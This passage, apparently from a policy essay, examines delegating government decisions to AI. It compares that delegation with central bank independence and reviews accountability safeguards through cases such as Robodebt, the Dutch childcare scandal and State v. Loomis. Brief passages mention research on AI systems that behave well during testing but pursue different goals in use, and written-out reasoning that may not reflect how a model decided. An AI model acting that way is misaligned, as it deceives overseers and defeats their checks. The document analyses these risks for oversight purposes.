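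Central banks may also be a weaker starting point for the comparison than Rost assumes. Legislators already struggle to judge bank supervision and how much weight a rate committee gives to employment, so delegating to an AI system would worsen an existing problem.

The precedent is more informative about how powers grow. Rost expects a successful AI system to gain new tasks because legislators would hand them over, a crisis would require quick action, and the limits of its job would be unclear. Central banks gained much larger powers after 2008 for similar reasons, with little change to their legal mandates.

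### Whether software is easier to control than officials

Coglianese and Lehr (2017) argued in *Regulating by Robot* that American agencies could control machine learning well enough to use it under existing law, partly because a programmer has to give the algorithm a precise mathematical goal. Many statutes, including the Fed's, are much vaguer, so the designer of a rate-setting model might have to choose a numerical weight for output.

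Testing could also reveal preferences that are hard to observe in people. The two committees in the earlier example were hard to tell apart because they faced shocks of different sizes. Overseers could present two models with the same 4-point shock. The model with a weight of 0.25 would accept an overshoot of 2 points, and the one with a weight of 1 would accept 3.2. Overseers could repeat the test with thousands of imaginary shocks before letting either model make a real decision. Rogoff's and Walsh's theories assume that society knows its central banker's preferences, which would be more realistic for a model tested this way than for a person.

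An AI model also has no career to protect. In remarks published by the Cato Institute, Friedman pointed out that politicians pursue their own interests just as business people do. A central banker might favour high interest rates in the hope of returning to a job at a bank, or low ones in the hope that the president will reappoint them, but a model has no such motives. The company that trains the model may have interests, though, and so may the officials who choose the company.

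Tests are less reassuring for more advanced systems. A model can respond well to every shock it is tested on and badly to one that nobody anticipated. Rost also cites research on systems that might appear to share their overseers' goals during testing and then pursue different goals in use. This is not a realistic worry for a forest of decision trees, but it would matter for a system that could tell a test from a real decision. A language model also learns much of its behaviour from examples, so its designer may have no single number like $\lambda$ to set.

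Greater control over an AI system is not always an advantage. A system that obeyed ministers perfectly might forecast very well, but it could not be what Majone calls a trustee, so it would be useless as a guarantee of low inflation. The argument that AI is controllable therefore supports using it for expertise but undermines using it for commitment, unless the people who control it are independent of ministers.

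### Whether officials can hide behind a machine

A finance minister can blame the central bank because it has a governor who can defend the decision in public and lose their reputation over it, which an AI system cannot do. Mustacchi (2026), in *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?*, warns that responsibility can be diluted among models, technical teams and policymakers, even when it is legally clear who made the decision. If a committee raised rates because of a faulty forecast, its members could blame the staff, the staff could blame the model, and the model's developers could blame the data.

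Delegating a decision to AI gives officials little legal protection. In *AI and Central Banks*, Liu, Gullo and Bechara, lawyers at the International Monetary Fund, say that central banks remain responsible for decisions that rely heavily on AI, including systems run by outside companies. They compare this to outsourcing, where a bank remains responsible for the work it hires a supplier to do.

It is unclear whether voters would accept an official's excuse that an algorithm was to blame. When a grading formula for cancelled school exams caused an outcry in England in 2020, the prime minister, Boris Johnson, blamed a "mutant algorithm", but his government had already been forced to abandon the grades. Bartling and Fischbacher's laboratory experiment doesn't settle the question, because its participants shifted blame to another person, whom the losers could punish. People might blame the official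 more if the decision was delegated to an AI system, because they would have nobody else to punish.

Central bankers also have a reason not to blame a model, because their independence depends on the public's belief in their expertise. The temptation to blame one is probably stronger for officials who make thousands of unpopular decisions about individuals, such as refusing benefits. A claimant may find it hard to argue with an official who says the computer made the decision.

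### Delegation by purchase and habit

Parliament gave the Bank of England control of interest rates through a published Act. AI usually enters government less visibly, when an agency buys a product or its staff start using a new tool. No legislature voted on the ECB's inflation model, though few people would expect a vote on a forecasting method, and the ECB has described the model publicly.

Advice can gradually become a decision. Mustacchi points out that a system that influences which trends and risks a bank considers relevant also influences the reasoning that follows. Suppose a committee receives a recommended interest rate from a model and accepts it at every meeting for five years. Its members still hold all the legal power, but they have probably stopped making the decision. This change would not appear in the statutes, just as laws on central bank independence may not reflect what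 happens between a finance minister and a governor.

Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, argue that delegating agency decisions to software can undermine the reason for having agencies. Legislatures give agencies power because agency staff have expertise and can respond to changing conditions. If an agency passes its decisions to software that its staff can't explain or adjust, it gives up the expertise and adaptability that justified its power. Calo and Citron would still let agencies adopt such tools, but only where the tools strengthen the case for having the agency.

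By this standard, the ECB's model is easy to defend, because it gives economists additional information that they are free to reject. A system that replaced caseworkers' judgement about how much home care a disabled person needs would be much harder to defend if nobody at the agency could explain its answers. The objection therefore depends more on how much expertise an agency's staff keep than on whether the agency uses AI.

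In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) worry that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state if many institutions delegate decisions to AI at once. This could happen through steps that each seem sensible at the time, without any AI system seizing power. They argue that governments respond to citizens partly because they need taxpayers, soldiers and staff. If AI took over more of the work people do, that need would shrink, and elections alone might not keep governments responsive.

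Central bank independence offers little guidance on this danger. It moved decisions from one group of people to another, and both groups live in the economy they manage and can refuse an improper order. Mair and Crouch made a comparable argument about the combined effect of taking many decisions out of elections, but they were also describing governments run by people. Kulveit and colleagues predict the combined effect of many replacements of people by AI, so one central bank's use of a forecasting model is little evidence for or against their prediction.

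Their argument does raise a problem that the legal comparison can hide, which is that delegation to AI may be hard to reverse in practice even when it is easy to reverse in law. A central bank could stop using an AI system tomorrow without asking Parliament, whereas the ECB's independence is protected by treaty. But after relying on AI for twenty years, an agency might have nobody left who could do the work. Parliament would not face this problem if it took back control of interest rates, because plenty of economists would still know how to set them.

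## Which accountability safeguards carried over to AI

Governments already use software to help decide who receives a benefit, keeps a visa or faces a tax inspection. Lawmakers and officials have created some counterpart for these systems to most of the safeguards on independent agencies. Duties to name a responsible official and to stop a faulty system have carried over best, while public comment has hardly carried over. But agencies often comply late or incompletely, and the EU has postponed its most detailed rules.

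### The main rules and when they apply

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include software that public authorities use to judge claims for benefits or asylum. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 because the technical standards and the national enforcement authorities were not ready in time. Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply for systems already in use by the new date, unless the design changes significantly. A welfare office that introduces a system in November 2027 could therefore run it for almost three years before the duties apply.

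Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. It bars fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, unless the person consents, a contract requires them, or a law authorizes them with suitable protections.

American federal agencies follow *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office. Its main duties apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, safety or access to services. In a companion memorandum on buying AI, the office tells agencies to avoid depending on a single supplier.

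Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making sorts systems into four levels of impact and requires a person to make the final decision at the top two. British government departments must describe their important algorithmic tools in a public register.

Neither the AI Act nor the American memorandum obviously covers a model that helps set interest rates, because both focus on safety and on decisions about particular people or organizations. A central bank would answer for such a model mainly through its existing duties to publish and testify.

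| Safeguard | For an independent agency | For an AI system that a government uses | Carried over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public mandate | A statute sets the goal and powers | The agency writes down the system's purpose; legislatures rarely vote on it | Partly |
| Reasons for decisions | The agency explains its decision, and courts can often check the explanation | EU law gives individuals some right to an explanation | Partly |
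| Published records | Minutes, votes and reports | Public registers in the US, Canada and Britain, with large gaps; EU registration duties postponed | Partly |
| Public comment | Regulators publish proposed rules and answer objections | US agencies must accept feedback "where appropriate" | Not in most cases |
| Appeal and judicial review | Courts can cancel many decisions | Existing appeals still apply, but secret or unexplained scores are hard to challenge | Partly |
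| Named responsible person | A governor or board | A US official signs to accept the risk; EU duty to assign human overseers postponed | Yes, on paper |
| Removal | Usually only for a good reason | Agencies can withdraw a system at any time, and US agencies must do so if it breaks the rules | Yes for the system, less clearly for officials |

### What administrative law can offer

*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws five lessons from administrative law, the rules that govern agencies. Caputo asks when people should let AI systems help govern AI, for example by proposing how capable a new model must be before it needs a full safety evaluation. The lessons also apply to other public decisions.

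One lesson is that legislatures and courts can oversee bodies that know more than they do without losing the benefit of that knowledge. Another is that legislatures should limit what they delegate. The US Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow and be explicit when it delegates a question of major importance. Caputo suggests that people might similarly keep control of decisions such as how the military uses autonomous AI.

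The third lesson is that procedure can partly make up for a lack of understanding. A judge who cannot tell whether a pollution limit is right can still check that the agency considered the evidence and gave its real reasons. The fourth is that public participation adds local knowledge and makes decisions more legitimate. Finally, relying on someone else's expertise is sometimes the right choice, because a legislature that tried to do all its agencies' work would have no time to represent voters.

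Coglianese and Lehr argue that agencies can use machine learning under existing law, partly because of how courts decide what procedure a person is owed. Courts weigh what the person has at stake, the risk of a mistake and the cost of extra steps, and an accurate algorithm can do well on those criteria. An agency can also defend its choice of algorithm by explaining the goal, the data and the test results. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* quotes a later article in which Coglianese and Lehr say that an intuitive link between the inputs and the decision is "not at all required".

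This is probably right as a reading of the law, but an algorithm can be more accurate on average and still treat one group worse. Suppose caseworkers make mistakes in 10 percent of 100,000 cases and an algorithm makes them in 6 percent. The algorithm makes 4,000 fewer mistakes, but if most of the remaining 6,000 affect people with irregular earnings, that group may be much worse off than before.

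### A mandate for the software: Robodebt

People with irregular earnings suffered most under Robodebt, the scheme Australia's government used from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare payments. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures usually covered a whole year. The software divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the average as actual income for each fortnight.

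Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and truthfully reports no income while she receives benefits for 13 fortnights. The software spreads her earnings evenly over the year, so it counts A$1,000 of income in each of those fortnights. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns, it calculates a debt of A$6,500 that she does not owe. Before Robodebt, staff would often have checked with her employer, but under the scheme she has to disprove the debt herself, perhaps with payslips from several years earlier.

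Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the law did not allow officials to calculate debts this way, but ministers approved the scheme without changing the law. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that averages could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and few other claimants learned of the rulings because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. The government did not concede the point until November 2019, when a claimant took it to the Federal Court.

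That court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government repaid the money and agreed to compensation of A$112 million in 2020 and a further A$475 million in 2025. Two mothers told a royal commission about sons who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

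The missing safeguard was a lawful mandate, because Parliament had never authorized the calculation. Nobody outside the government had to approve it before it affected hundreds of thousands of people. People could appeal, but each appeal corrected only one debt and did not change the method.

Current rules would only partly fill this gap. Under the American memorandum, an agency must state a high-impact system's purpose and expected benefit before using it, and someone who did not work on the system must review the assessment. But that reviewer works for the same agency. *Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'* (Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça, 2026) similarly calls for people to record the goals they give to AI agents, so that responsibility can be traced. Such a record would have shown who chose to average incomes, but it would not have made the choice lawful.

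The memorandum also leaves out software that only follows rules written by people, so it would not have covered Robodebt. Canada's directive includes such software, which is the better approach because a false debt does the same harm whether the program that produced it is simple or complex.

### Reasons for decisions: the Dutch childcare scandal

In the Netherlands, parents received a childcare allowance in advance and had to prove their costs later. From 2013 the tax authority used a model trained on past applications to give new ones a risk score, and officials checked those with the highest scores. Until 2018 the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. The officials did not know why an application had scored highly, so they could not tell whether the score reflected a likely error or the parent's nationality.

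Being singled out could ruin a family, because the authority interpreted the law as all or nothing. Parents who could not prove they had paid a few hundred euros of their own share might have to return the whole year's allowance, and some owed tens of thousands of euros. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, accepted this interpretation until October 2019. When parents asked why they were under suspicion, some received files with most of the text blacked out.

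The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, but Mark Rutte remained prime minister after the next election. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million that year for unlawfully using nationality data. By 2025 the government had recognized more than 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000.

The model caused only part of this harm. Many families came under suspicion through ordinary investigations of childcare agencies, and people had chosen the all-or-nothing interpretation of the rule. The model did not cause appeals to fail either, since judges could have softened the rule sooner. But the reasons for suspicion were missing at every stage. A human check adds little if the reviewer cannot see why the model flagged a case, and parents could not answer a suspicion that nobody would explain to them.

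Newer systems may give reasons that are fluent but wrong. American courts require an agency to give its real reasons rather than a justification invented afterwards, and Caputo hopes that methods for examining AI models could offer a stronger guarantee of this than people can. One such method is to read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but this does not always reflect how the model reached its answer, and the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that it is becoming less reliable. If reasons cannot be trusted, judges and legislators lose the same evidence, so Rost expects safeguards to fail together.

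### Whether explanations give the public control

The AI Act would give people a limited right to reasons. Under *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, someone seriously affected by a high-risk system's output can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, notes that this right matters only where the GDPR does not already provide one. The postponement does not mention the right, but the rules that define high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use it before then.

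Pamuk argues that even accurate explanations to individuals do not let the public control a system. From one common type, people learn what they would have to change to get a different decision. An applicant for a residence permit, for example, might learn that they need more money in the bank. Such an explanation helps the applicant, but it also gives the state more influence over how people live and does not show whether the rule is fair.

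Pamuk's example is "Catch and Revoke", a policy the US State Department announced in March 2025. It uses AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for terrorist groups. According to news reports, the government revoked 1,400 visas in the first six weeks. It did not show the students its evidence. If it had told them which phrases the software flagged, other students could have kept their visas by deleting those phrases, and the explanation would have helped the government suppress lawful speech.

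Publishing technical details has a different drawback, since few people can understand them. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a model to help staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The county released much of its data and commissioned outside studies, but researchers still disagree about whether the model is biased against black families. In Pamuk's view, this openness gave experts more influence, while county officials never justified their aims in a public forum accessible to the affected families.

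Pamuk instead wants officials to justify the whole system in ordinary language by explaining what it is meant to achieve, which mistakes they chose to risk, and who gains and loses. Something like this happened with England's school grading formula in 2020. Almost 40 percent of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost most. Once the government explained that it had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep results close to those of earlier years, people could see which choices had caused the harm. Pamuk says that the formula broke no law and that the public rejected it on political grounds.

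Central banks already explain themselves in roughly this way. The governor of the Bank of England has to explain why the interest rate suits the whole economy, but the Bank does not tell individual borrowers how to qualify for a lower one. The Bank's experience also suggests a limit to Pamuk's proposal, because during the inflation surge chancellors mostly accepted the governor's explanations and changed nothing. Pamuk acknowledges that justifications help only if the public is paying attention and can impose consequences.

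### Published records

Governments were slow to fill their registers. Britain made its register compulsory for central government departments in 2024, but a parliamentary committee found only 33 entries in January 2025. Canada publishes an impact assessment for each system its directive covers. In 2024 researchers counted 303 AI tools in the Canadian government, which had published 18 assessments. Many of those tools did not need an assessment because they made no decisions about the public, but it is hard to know how many without the missing records.

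American agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt the required practices for high-impact AI or stop using it. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their progress. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 high-impact systems in use. NASA had not finished an independent review of its only such system. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had posted no update.

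The problems continued after the deadline. An inspector general found that the IRS kept inconsistent records of its data checks (FedScoop, *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*, 2026). *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argues that DHS and its immigration enforcement agency failed to meet even minimal standards.

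An inventory also contains less information than the documents behind it. PEER's *Groups Appeal EPA's Refusal to Release Impact Assessments* (2026) describes two campaign groups' attempt to obtain the Environmental Protection Agency's assessments of its high-impact tools. A completed form shows only that somebody wrote an answer, so outsiders need the assessment to judge whether the answer is good.

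Agencies can avoid most of these duties by deciding that a system is not high-impact. Around the deadline, the Department of Energy reclassified two systems this way and the Environmental Protection Agency reclassified one. Some of these changes may have been reasonable, since Energy's two were general office assistants. The Small Business Administration reported no high-impact systems at all. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the agency's inspector general later called for better classification.

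The line is particularly hard to draw when software only advises. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) describes guidance from the government's personnel office that AI used to help evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the stricter category. But if a manager interviews only the ten applicants the software ranks highest, the software has in effect rejected everyone else.

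### Public comment when AI drafts the rules

An agency usually has to consult the public before it changes a pollution limit, but not before it starts using an AI system to enforce the limit. The American memorandum requires agencies to let the public submit feedback on high-impact systems "where appropriate" and to use that feedback, but not to reply to it. The AI Act requires many public authorities to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it, which obliges them more to consider the public than to consult it. The amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lets these authorities reuse parts of an existing data protection assessment.

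AI has also begun to affect the rules. In 2025 the Trump administration looked for regulations to abolish using an AI tool, which reviewed more than 1,000 sections of housing rules in under two weeks. A housing department employee told *The Washington Post* that the tool had misread the law in several places. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini model, and that the department's top lawyer had told colleagues the rules did not need to be perfect.

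The duty to consult still applies to these rules, because it does not depend on who or what drafted them. But *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports growing concern that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend. If a model writes both the rule and its justification, a court may have trouble establishing why the agency chose that rule. Commenters can use AI too, and a flood of fake comments would be harder to detect if each were worded differently.

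### Appeals and secret scores

The best-known American case on secret algorithms concerned Eric Loomis, whom Wisconsin police linked to a drive-by shooting in 2013. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It rated Loomis a high risk on all three scales. The judge mentioned the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison.

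In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his sentence because the judge had seen scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. He argued that he could not contest the scores because the company that made the program kept its method secret. Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence, reasoning that he could check the questionnaire answers and criminal record that the program used, and that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. But it ruled that a score must not determine a sentence, and that reports containing scores must warn judges about the secret method and about studies suggesting that the program overrates the risk from minority offenders.

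The warnings only partly address the problem. Loomis could correct a mistake in his record, but he could not find out whether the program gave too much weight to his age, for example. A judge who reads that a score may be unreliable also cannot tell how much to discount it.

The following year, teachers in Houston had more success than the Wisconsin defendant in challenging secret scores. Their school district used the scores, which were based on pupils' test results, in decisions about dismissing teachers. A federal judge let the case go to trial because the teachers had no way to check their scores, and the district agreed to stop using unverifiable scores to dismiss teachers. The cases differ partly because the Wisconsin judge had other grounds for the sentence.

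European courts have made it harder for organizations to avoid the rules on automated decisions by having a person nominally make the final decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender relies heavily on it. In 2025 it added that people are entitled to an intelligible account of how a system used their data, and that a formula alone is not enough. The Dutch tax authority could once have argued that Article 22 did not apply because officials checked the selected claims, but that defence would be weaker now.

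The American memorandum directs agencies to offer a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", but a footnote specifies that the memorandum creates no rights for the public. If an agency ignored it, a person affected would therefore have to sue under another law. FedScoop found that the State Department's AI inventory gave no information about an appeal process for either of its high-impact systems.

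Appeals also matter more when a contractor gains from refusals. In January 2026 Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, began a trial in six states in which companies use AI to help decide whether certain treatments qualify for payment. Each company receives a share of the money it saves Medicare. A clinician must approve every refusal, and patients keep their usual right to appeal, but many sick people may give up before appealing.

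### Responsible officials and removal

The American memorandum requires a named official to sign each high-impact system's assessment and so accept the risk. The EU's written requirements go further. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, an authority must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, tell people when AI helps decide their case, and suspend a system it has reason to think is dangerous.

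Human oversight requires staff. An IT official at the US Department of Agriculture says that the department can no longer sustain it for AI systems (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). An employee who had to check 400 decisions in an eight-hour day would have 72 seconds for each, and could be blamed for the system's mistakes without having had a real chance to prevent them.

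Removing an AI system is much easier than removing a central banker. US federal agencies must stop using a high-impact AI system that does not meet the requirements, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. The Department of Labor told FedScoop that it had paused or ended every use that did not meet the requirements. The Department of Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact systems or moved them back to development.

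But withdrawing a system does not deter the people who might approve the next one. After the British grading failure, the head of the exams regulator and the most senior civil servant in the education department lost their jobs. In 2024, an Australian inquiry found that 12 current and former public servants had breached their code of conduct 97 times over Robodebt. Two of them, former heads of government departments, faced no penalty because they had already left the public service.
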